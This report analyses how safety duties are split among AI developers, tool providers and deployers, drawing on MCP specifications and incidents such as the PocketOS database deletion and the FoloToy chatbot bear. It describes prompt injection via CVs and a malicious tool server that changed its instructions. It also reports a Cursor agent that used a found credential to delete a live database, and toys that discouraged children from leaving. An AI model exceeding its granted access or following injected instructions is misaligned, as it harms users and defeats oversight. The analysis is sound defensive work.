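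On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

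Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court doesn't seem to have decided by early December.

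The lawsuits concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, so they haven't settled whose rules should govern the use of a model. In practice, the department is solving the problem by changing suppliers, and Anthropic's limits can't protect anyone from a system that no longer uses its model. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

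The appeals ruling also creates a problem for developers that want their limits to work. A promise in a contract is easy to break unnoticed, especially on a classified network, where the developer may see very little. Building the limit into the model is more reliable, but the majority saw a security risk in the possibility that Anthropic would do something like this.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both have special arrangements for governments. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. National security uses need OpenAI's approval, and its conditions cover mass domestic surveillance and human judgment over the use of force. Both developers keep the right to refuse, but the customer can still use another supplier.

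### Grok and the limits of blaming users

In the Grok case, the developer had technical control and could clearly see what was happening. Elon Musk's company xAI developed the chatbot Grok and also owned the social network X. In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it publicly posted large numbers of sexualised images of women and some of children.

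X at first stressed users' responsibility and warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. There is a case for this position. The user picks the victim and writes the request, many photo edits are harmless, and a user who deliberately makes an illegal image shouldn't escape punishment just because AI generated it.

But punishing users works only after the image exists, and it requires finding each of them. The victims had not agreed to any terms that could protect them. xAI ran the model and could filter its output, and X could see the results on its own platform. Later in January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people so that they appear in revealing clothing. If the company could add such a block within weeks, it's hard to argue that only users could have prevented the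 harm.

EU lawmakers then put the duty on the provider by banning systems without reasonable safeguards against such images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Terms that make users responsible can still support a claim against those users. But for a system like Grok, regulators would need to test whether the block works, including when users rephrase their requests.

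## Who must enforce safety when an AI agent uses outside tools?

Technical standards also assign safeguards, often without any contract between the firms. The main standard for AI agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to outside tools such as calendars, databases and email. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024. The US National Security Agency calls it the de facto standard in its security guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the MCP project plans to release the next one on 30 March 2027.

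### One request, from the recruiter to the calendar and back

Suppose the small firm turns its hiring tool into an agent, and a recruiter asks it to book interviews with the five highest-ranked applicants. The firm's software is the host application, the program that runs the agent, connects it to tools and shows approval requests. The calendar company is the tool provider. It runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The request then goes through these steps:

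1. The host asks the calendar server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs.
2. The host gives the model this list along with the recruiter's request.
3. The model picks a tool for creating events and fills in an applicant's name and a time.
4. The host decides whether to go ahead, and may ask the recruiter to approve.
5. The host sends the call to the server, which adds the interview to the calendar and returns the result.
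6. The host passes the result to the model, which either calls another tool or tells the recruiter that the interviews are booked.

All communication between the model and the calendar passes through the host, which can block a call or inspect a result. The host is also the only party that holds the whole conversation. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers should receive only the context they need and shouldn't see into other servers. This protects the applicants' privacy, but the calendar company can't tell whether the recruiter asked for five interviews or fifty.

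The protocol's designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", so they gave the host the harder work of handling consent, security policies and the boundaries between servers. This fits Fraser and Suzor's principle, since the host has both knowledge and control. The drawback is that almost anyone can publish a server. The NSA warns that developers can deploy one quickly without fully understanding the security implications.

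### Which duties are mandatory?

In the specification, "MUST" marks a mandatory rule and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation. Most of the rules in the table come from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). Some formally apply to the "client", the connector inside the host that communicates with one server, so the table lists them as the host's duties.

| Safeguard | Party | Status |
|---|---|---|
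| Check all inputs to a tool | Server | Mandatory |
| Control access and limit how often agents can call a tool | Server | Mandatory |
| Clean a tool's output before returning it | Server | Mandatory |
| Distrust a tool's description of its own risks, unless the server is trusted | Host | Mandatory |
| Let a person refuse tool calls | Host | Recommended |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Host | Recommended |
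| Show the user the inputs before sending them | Host | Recommended |
| Check results before passing them to the model | Host | Recommended |
| Keep a log of tool use | Host | Recommended |
| Use the protocol's own authorization system | Host and server | Optional |

The specification gives the server most of the mandatory duties, even though the host has more control over what the agent does. These duties are also weaker than statutory ones. A calendar company that doesn't check its inputs violates the specification, but no authority fines it for that. A contract could add a penalty, but many agents call services without a negotiated contract, and it's unclear whether the AI Act requires a written agreement for services that an agent calls while running.

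The Model Context Protocol's rules on consent are confusing. Its overview says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the specification makes such words binding only when they are in capitals, and this "must" isn't. The rule on consent that does use capitals only recommends that a person be able to refuse. A host that books interviews without asking anyone can therefore still conform to the specification. Under the overview, users are also supposed to understand every operation they consent to, which a host can hardly verify.

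The overview acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This is because MCP mainly defines the format of messages. The server receives the tool's name and inputs but no proof that anyone approved the call, so a call to the calendar looks the same whether the recruiter studied it, clicked without reading or never saw it.

Logs could help establish what happened, but the host is only advised to keep them. The NSA found that many implementations record very little or nothing. If the agent rejects the wrong applicant by email, the small firm may be unable to show whether the recruiter approved the message.

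The July 2026 version leaves even more to the firms that build on the protocol, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as shifting critical security responsibilities to developers and platform operators. For example, MCP no longer has sessions that link one call to the next. If a server needs to remember a shortlist of applicants, it gives the shortlist an identifier, and the model includes that identifier in later calls. The Model Context Protocol specification advises but doesn't require servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the identifier. If a server skips the check, anyone who obtains the identifier might be able to open the shortlist.

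### Why hosts shouldn't trust a tool's own risk labels

A tool provider can label each tool with annotations that indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If the provider omits the annotations, the host should assume the riskier answer to each of these questions.

The labels let a host skip the approval prompt for a tool that only reads data. But the tool provider writes them, so a dishonest provider, the kind a host most needs to guard against, can label a tool as read-only when it deletes files. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a label it can't trust. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it.

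Hosts may rely on labels from servers they trust, but the specification lets them decide which servers to trust. In March 2026, most hosts treated any installed server as trusted. On such a host, a recruiter who installs a calendar server also decides, probably without realising it, that the host can rely on the server's labels.

A tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has, so even an accurate label can miss the danger. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The hiring agent could easily meet all three conditions, since it reads applications, applicants can write anything in their CVs, and it sends email. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV, and the model might follow it and send out other people's applications. This could happen even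 if the CV reader and the email tool were both labelled accurately, because only the host is in a position to notice that the agent has both.

The maintainers therefore advise developers to base safety guarantees on something other than a tool's labels. If the retailer needs to be sure that a tool can't send data out, it should use network controls or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. In March, five proposals for new labels or related features were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. Better labels would help hosts decide when to ask for approval, but they wouldn't stop a tool from acting contrary to its label.

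### What an approval prompt asks of the user

An approval prompt is partly technical enforcement, because the host blocks the call until someone approves it. But it also makes the user, rather than the host's developer, decide whether the call is safe. That works well when the user has information the software lacks. The recruiter can easily see that the agent has picked the wrong applicant or a public holiday. She is much less able to judge whether a database command will delete records, and in March 2026 no host showed a tool's risk labels in its approval prompts.

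The number of prompts is also a problem. An agent that books 40 interviews might ask for approval 40 times, and the recruiter may have stopped reading the prompts by the thirtieth. Reed and colleagues think regulated businesses should counter this kind of automation bias through staff training and internal processes, so in the hiring example that responsibility would fall to the retailer.

There is little public evidence on how often people approve tool calls without checking them. A host's developer can measure how often users accept approval prompts, but a high rate doesn't prove carelessness if nearly all the requests are harmless. A better test would mix harmful calls with ordinary ones and measure how many people refuse the harmful ones. Until someone runs such tests on the main products, it's hard to know how much protection an approval prompt adds.

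According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, developers who build autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and use sandboxes instead. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do even if nobody is paying attention. However, it doesn't prevent bad decisions within the agent's permissions, so an agent with calendar access could still invite the wrong people.

Other controls let the employer decide in advance. Google Cloud offers detailed permissions, audit logs and a filter for manipulated content on its own MCP servers, and GitHub lets organisations switch off MCP for users of its Copilot assistant, as TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports. GitHub also has a read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on. These controls don't depend on a tired recruiter, but they belong to particular products and the protocol doesn't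 guarantee them, so a retailer that changes suppliers could lose them.

Prompts also don't work if nobody is there to answer them. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project described a draft extension for file transfers in which the host asks the user before sending a file. If no user is present, "agent policy" determines whether the transfer goes ahead, so whoever wrote that policy has decided in advance, without seeing the file.

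### When an approval covers too much or goes out of date

One approval can give an agent far more access than a task requires. The NSA describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket permission to act on their behalf. Malicious or compromised tools could then read and publish users' private code, which users had not knowingly agreed to when they approved the connection.

A tool can also change after the user has approved it. The specification allows servers to change the tools they offer. It recommends that servers supporting change notices send them to hosts that have requested them. According to the NSA, a server that a user already trusts can often gain new abilities or access to new data without another approval. Researchers demonstrated the danger with a server that presented harmless instructions at installation and later switched to malicious ones. The new instructions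 led the host to expose the user's WhatsApp messages from a separate, trusted server.

A host could address part of this by saving the tool descriptions the user approved and asking again if they change. That wouldn't catch a change in the server's hidden code, and asking after every small update would create more prompts for people to ignore. A group within the Model Context Protocol project still lists as an open question whether such changes should count as new versions, reasons to ask for approval again, or security events.

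The tool provider could add its own check, such as a delay before it deletes anything permanently. Such checks matter when the host's safeguards fail, as they did when an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company.

### How many tool servers lack authentication?

Authentication establishes who is calling a server, and authorization determines what that caller may do. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the protocol's own authorization system optional. A server that supports it must check each access token, a digital pass, and reject any that wasn't issued for that server. A server that doesn't support it still has the general duty to control access and must do so another way.

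The software vendor Hyrax (2026) writes on its blog that 91.5% of servers weren't running the authorization layer that the July version strengthened. The figure appears to come from the security company Astrix, which found that 8.5% of servers used OAuth, the login standard on which MCP's system is based. Hyrax also describes OAuth as mandatory for servers reached over the web, which conflicts with the specification.

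The 91.5% of servers without OAuth are not necessarily open to anyone. Some may use a fixed password or key, which is weaker than OAuth in some ways but still keeps strangers out. Others run on the user's own computer, and the specification recommends that these servers get their credentials from that computer rather than use the specification's authorization system.

A reliable count of servers with no authentication is hard to find. It would require finding servers on the public internet and recording which ones accept a connection without credentials, and even that would miss servers inside company networks. The NSA says, without giving a number, that many implementations omit authentication entirely and that those with it often fail to distinguish between permission to read data and permission to delete it. It recommends that organisations scan their own networks for servers that anyone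 can use without logging in. The retailer would have to do this itself or pay someone to, even though the protocol makes the server responsible for controlling access.

### Who should check the inputs?

A 2026 dispute concerned MCP's local mode, in which the host starts a tool server as a program on the same computer. The security company OX Security reported that unsafe inputs at this step could let an attacker run commands on the computer. Its research led to official catalogue entries for more than ten vulnerabilities, rated high or critical, in products built with MCP, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

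OX wanted the protocol itself changed and objected to expecting 200,000 developers to clean their inputs. Anthropic confirmed that the behaviour was intentional and declined to modify the protocol. Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected", but OX says the company considers the local mode a secure default and input checking the developer's responsibility.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar view of local servers in general. Anyone who runs a malicious server has already let it run code on their computer, so the official software kits don't try to protect the host and the server from each other. The policy says the local mode "is not a sandbox" and leaves it to whoever deploys the server to isolate it by running it with reduced privileges.

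The maintainers have a reasonable case. A program that starts other programs has to accept some commands, and the maintainers of a general software kit can't know which commands a particular product should allow. The small firm knows that its hiring agent needs only a calendar and an email server, so it could block everything else.

But OX found the problem in at least ten products, including the coding tool Windsurf, which suggests that many developers don't make these checks reliably. The shared kits could refuse unfamiliar commands unless a developer expressly allowed them. This safer default would reach far more products than a warning in the documentation. Developers would still have to decide what to allow, but their products would no longer be exposed if they forgot. The change would probably break some existing products, which is a real drawback for such a widely used standard.

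### What agent developers publish about safety

Since safety depends so much on the host, a retailer choosing an agent would want to know how its developer tested it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with developers.

| Disclosure | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| System card (a safety and evaluation document) for the agent itself | 4 |
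| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No third-party testing | 23 |

The AI Agent Index looked for 1,350 items of information, 45 for each agent, and found nothing public for 227 of them. The missing items were mostly about safety and how agents interact with outside systems. A buyer would need to understand both before connecting an agent to its own tools.

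These figures cover only what developers publish, and some developers may test their agents carefully without releasing the results. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, so some entries may be incomplete. The Index also describes agents as of 2025, and newer products may come with more documentation.

The AI Agent Index also rates autonomy on a five-level scale, where a higher level means less human involvement. Browser agents, which operate websites for their users, were at levels 4 and 5 and offered little chance to intervene during a task. Business agents were at levels 1 and 2 while people were designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once in use. The retailer might therefore have a manager who reviews every step while setting up the hiring agent, but no one who reviews the steps it takes afterwards.

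Most of the agents run on a few families of models, mainly GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a flaw or fix in one developer's model can affect many agents at once. The developer could also monitor these agents for unsafe behaviour, but no formal arrangement for this seems to exist. The developer might also see that the model requested a tool but not whether anyone approved the call.

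## What happened where each party relied on another to enforce the control?

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In 2025 a talking teddy bear told testers how to light matches, and in 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman. In each case, at least one party had left a safeguard to another. These cases are well known because they went badly, so they can't show how common such failures are. But investigators, journalists and the companies involved have described them in enough detail to trace who relied on whom. Some of that reliance was documented before the harm. The rest comes from what people said afterwards, when they had reasons to defend themselves.

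### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Anysphere's Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent ran into a problem with its login details. It then found an API token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at its cloud host, Railway. The deletion took one command and about nine seconds.

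The safeguard here was anything that would stop one mistaken command from permanently destroying the data. No single document assigned it to anyone, but Cursor's documentation gave part of the job to the user. In October 2025, Cursor's *Agent Security* page said that every terminal command needed the user's approval by default, and it recommended reviewing each one. Users who accepted the risk could turn approvals off. They could also list commands the agent could run without asking, but Cursor did not consider that list a security control.

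Railway warned in its API documentation that the delete command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data", and left the caller to make sure the command was right. PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's project settings.

It was on record before the deletion that Cursor relied on users to review commands and that Railway relied on whoever held a valid token. What PocketOS relied on is known only from what its founder, Jer Crane, said afterwards. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected" (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). In Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he says more specifically that PocketOS had used the best model on the market with explicit safety rules, a setup he called "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do".

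That is only partly right, because Cursor also told developers to review every command. The agent sent the deletion through the terminal, so under the default settings Cursor should have asked someone to approve it. Someone may have approved it, PocketOS may have turned approvals off, or Cursor's check may have failed. The main public accounts don't say which happened, and it greatly affects how much responsibility PocketOS has.

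Crane had better grounds for trusting Railway. An earlier post by Railway's Abdelwahab, published by February 2026, had described delayed deletion of volumes as the default. On its *Backups* page, Railway offered daily, weekly or monthly backups as a way to recover anything stored in a volume. Crane says the documentation also mentioned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but that he didn't know this.

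Five barriers could have prevented the loss or limited it:

| Barrier | Who could supply it | State on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Rules telling the agent not to guess or destroy things | PocketOS, Cursor | In place, but the agent broke them |
| Approval before a terminal command | Cursor by offering it, PocketOS by leaving it on | On by default; PocketOS's setting is unknown |
| A token limited to the task | Railway by offering it, PocketOS by choosing it | The token covered the whole account |
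| A confirmation or delay before deletion | Railway | A 48-hour delay on the dashboard, none in the API |
| Backups that survive the deletion | Railway, or PocketOS by keeping its own copy | Railway had off-site copies, which PocketOS couldn't see |

The first barrier was the weakest because a written rule makes a model more likely to behave as intended but doesn't guarantee it. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is poor evidence of what went wrong inside the model, though much of the press coverage treated it as a confession. As Live Science points out, AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation in front of them. The reply does suggest that the agent had been given rules against guessing, which fits Crane's account.

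The two companies described the token differently. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted a fully permission API token". When critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Both descriptions can be true, because someone at PocketOS had created the token and left it where the agent could read it. The token was meant only for simple jobs such as managing web domains, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

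Railway did offer narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and a customer can restrict a project token to one environment. He concedes that it wasn't obvious which type to pick when creating a token, and that the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required. A token restricted to staging would presumably have kept the agent away from the live database. But none of these three types limits what a token can do in the places where it works. Crane complained that a key for managing domains should never be able to delete a database. Only the fourth option on Railway's list, a login system for third-party apps with detailed permissions, addresses that.

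The missing delay is the hardest part for Railway to defend, because it had already built one. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API was immediate. On Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, describes deleting the wrong volume through the API, without an AI agent, and losing live data on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The reply's exact date isn't shown, so it may have come after PocketOS's loss, but at least one customer had reported the problem before that loss.

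### Getting the data back

At first PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of bookings. Its staff spent the weekend rebuilding records from payment histories, calendars and emails, while rental shops couldn't find reservations for customers who were arriving. Crane's post about the incident on X drew millions of views. On Sunday he wrote that Railway had recovered the data, and Cooper told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch.

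The backups had never been completely gone. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. In his statement, Cooper mentions both kinds of backup but doesn't say which one his team used.

This safeguard worked in the end, but PocketOS couldn't use it without Railway's help. Hackread reports that Railway took more than 30 hours to say clearly whether recovery was possible. The customer on the forum was told that the deletion was permanent, and the thread records no recovery. Railway might have been able to restore that data too. If so, recovery depended partly on whether a customer's complaint reached the chief executive.

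Railway then changed the API so that deletions made through it can be undone for 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, confirms this and gives the PocketOS incident as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's access level clearer.

Abdelwahab writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward". That is true of this particular command, provided someone notices the deletion within two days. He also writes that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's own MCP server because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. This is less convincing. A fixed set keeps an agent from inventing new commands, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. The PocketOS agent also didn't use the MCP server, since it had found a key that worked without it.

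Little of Cursor's account is available. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). On its security page in May, Cursor still described approval as the default and warned users never to choose "Run Everything", a mode that skips all safety checks.

A later release moves part of this job from the user to software. Under Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the user's list run at once and others run in a sandbox where possible. A second AI model reviews the remaining actions and decides whether to allow them, try another approach or ask the user. The release note doesn't mention PocketOS, so there's no evidence that the incident prompted the change. Fewer approval prompts might help tired users pay attention to the ones that remain. However, the second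 model would have to recognise a dangerous command from its text, and the command in this case identified the volume only by an ID number, which didn't show that it held live data.

### Chatbot toys and the companies behind the models

Toy makers have begun putting chatbots into stuffed animals and small robots. These toys need a safeguard that keeps them from discussing dangerous or sexual subjects with young children. Toy makers usually don't train the model themselves, so they rent one from a developer whose own chatbot may not be meant for children.

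A March 2026 letter to the US Federal Trade Commission, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), cites OpenAI's answer to whether ChatGPT is safe for all ages. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13, that it may produce inappropriate output, and that parents and educators should be careful. The letter asks why OpenAI would then agree to work with Mattel, one of the largest toy companies.

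The age limit applies to ChatGPT, but toy makers use OpenAI's models through its API, which has different terms. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, those terms prohibit products that "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" minors but otherwise allow developers broad access. OpenAI therefore leaves it to the toy maker to make an adult model suitable for a child. Google's terms for its Gemini models are stricter and prohibit products for anyone under 18.

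The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested several AI toys for its yearly safety report, *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). The worst results came from Kumma, a teddy bear that FoloToy sold with an OpenAI model. Kumma told the testers how to light matches and talked about sexual fetishes. The report also found that two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Adults did the testing, so the results show what these toys can say to a child but not how often they say it.

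In a separate test, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, found that 27% of AI toys' outputs were inappropriate for children, including content about self-harm, drugs and unsafe role-play. That percentage depends on what the testers asked, and it would probably be lower in ordinary play. Common Sense Media attributes the problem to companies training the models on adult content and adding protections for children afterwards, which leaves gaps.

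The developers' terms show that they relied on toy makers. What FoloToy relied on is much less clear. It may have assumed that the model's built-in refusals were enough, and parents may have assumed that someone had tested the teddy bear before selling it for children. Both are plausible, but they are inferences from how the product turned out. OpenAI's advice to parents to be careful is also of little use to parents who don't know the bear contains an OpenAI model.

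OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025, after PIRG published its findings, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). OpenAI runs the model and could in principle have noticed the problem itself, but it suspended FoloToy only after an outside group bought the toy and talked to it.

In 2026 PIRG tested how developers vet toy makers by signing up as a toy company called "PIRG AI Toy Inc." Gadget Review reports that most of the developers asked only for an email address, a credit card and agreement to their terms. PIRG then built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes. It never sold a toy, so the test doesn't show whether the developers would have caught it later through monitoring.

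The same investigation found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models. Futurism reports that at least five toys on sale online claimed to use Gemini, despite Google's ban. Some of those claims could be false, since a toy maker might advertise a famous model it doesn't use. But if they are true, the ban wasn't keeping Google's models out of toys.

FoloToy also still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 after its suspension, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. The claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name. Futurism raises a third possibility, that FoloToy was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but GPT-5.1 isn't one of those, so the claim would still be false. OpenAI didn't say which explanation was right. If signing up takes only an email address and a credit card, closing one account is unlikely to keep a company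 out for long.

### The 2018 Uber crash

The same problem arose in an older case, with a trained employee instead of a customer. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo, and one operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary report that May and its full findings in November 2019.

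The safeguard was emergency braking, which two systems in the car could have provided. Volvo had built in automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber's engineers had also restricted hard braking in their own system, because false alarms could make the car brake for no reason. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting. If the braking its design allowed could no longer prevent a collision, it only sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually.

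That left the operator, whom Uber's rules required to watch the road and banned from using a phone. Uber told the NTSB that it relied on her to intervene, and the preliminary report added that the system was not designed to alert her when hard braking was needed. Uber said this after the crash, but the braking was already disabled in the car's design, so the reliance is well documented. It's harder to know what the operator relied on. She may have come to trust a car that usually drove itself without trouble. The NTSB discusses this kind of complacency at length, but her trust in the car is an inference from her behaviour.

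The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it couldn't predict where she was going. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent and began its one-second wait. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had spent much of the trip looking at her phone, and she looked up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

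The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's loose supervision of automated car testing. Arizona had in effect relied on Uber to test safely, much as Uber relied on its operator to watch the road.

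Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car, removed the one-second wait, monitored operators in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below ten miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but even a much less favourable result would still have suggested that switching the braking off reduced Herzberg's chance of survival.

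### Which barrier would have been cheapest?

For PocketOS it was probably the 48-hour delay, which Railway could have added. Railway had already written the feature for its website, and it extended the delay to the API within four days of the incident. The delay protects every customer, including those who have never thought about token permissions. But Railway has to store deleted data for two more days, and a customer who wants data deleted immediately may have to wait.

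Crane wanted a stricter control, arguing that destructive operations "must require confirmation that cannot be auto-completed by an agent", such as a code sent by text message. This would stop a deletion before it happened, but it would also interrupt the automated scripts that many customers run unattended, whereas a delay lets those scripts keep working.

PocketOS could also have used a token with narrower permissions or kept a recent copy of its database with another company. Either precaution might have taken an afternoon, and the copy would have helped even if Railway itself had failed. But every Railway customer would have to realise that the same precaution was necessary and then take it separately.

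Before selling the bear, FoloToy could have tested it as PIRG did, by talking to it at length. That would have taken a few days of staff time at most, though a careless toy maker is the least likely to do it. Developers could ask at sign-up whether a product is for children, which takes very little effort but depends on an honest answer. A better option might be to search system prompts automatically for toys, since a prompt that describes a friendly bear for five-year-olds would be easy to find. Some of the results would be harmless, such as a novelist writing dialogue for a toy, so someone would still have to check them.

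Uber could have started by reviewing a sample of the recordings it already had each week. This would have cost far less than putting a second operator in every car, and might have revealed that some operators were looking at their phones. It would not have helped in emergencies that even an attentive driver would notice too late. Keeping Volvo's automatic braking on would have helped in many of those, but Uber first had to fix the radar interference, which it did only after the crash.

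## Do deployers carry out the duties they are given?

Surveys and compliance studies can give some idea of how often deployers neglect their duties. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so most of the evidence comes from the United States. Researchers there have studied employers under a New York City law on hiring tools, hospitals that use predictive models, and social networks that promised to label AI-generated content.

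### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose among applicants or candidates for promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The law places no duties on the company that sells the tool, so if the retailer in the hiring example were in New York, the retailer would have to get the audit and the small firm that built the tool would not.

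The auditor compares how often each group advances. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these documents in October and November 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

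| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without New York City jobs open | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers posted both documents. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so we can learn little from it about restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

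### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, but Wright and colleagues don't. They list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
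- It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk.
- It sends the notice by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of these would be violations. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

The third reason probably matters a lot. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two retailers could therefore use the same ranking tool and have different duties. A retailer that says its recruiters weigh the ranking and the interview equally is outside the law, and applicants can't check whether that is true. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

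An employer that has an audit may also have good reason to hide it. A low ratio isn't illegal under Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use it in a discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching. It may have stopped using the tool, and it didn't reply when the researchers asked. Selective publication would explain these results well, though Wright and colleagues can't prove it.

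The law may have changed some behaviour. One employer said it had complied by no longer using its tools for New York jobs. Any bias in the tools no longer affects those applicants, but they now depend on human reviewers, whom nobody has to audit for bias.

### Audits with missing data

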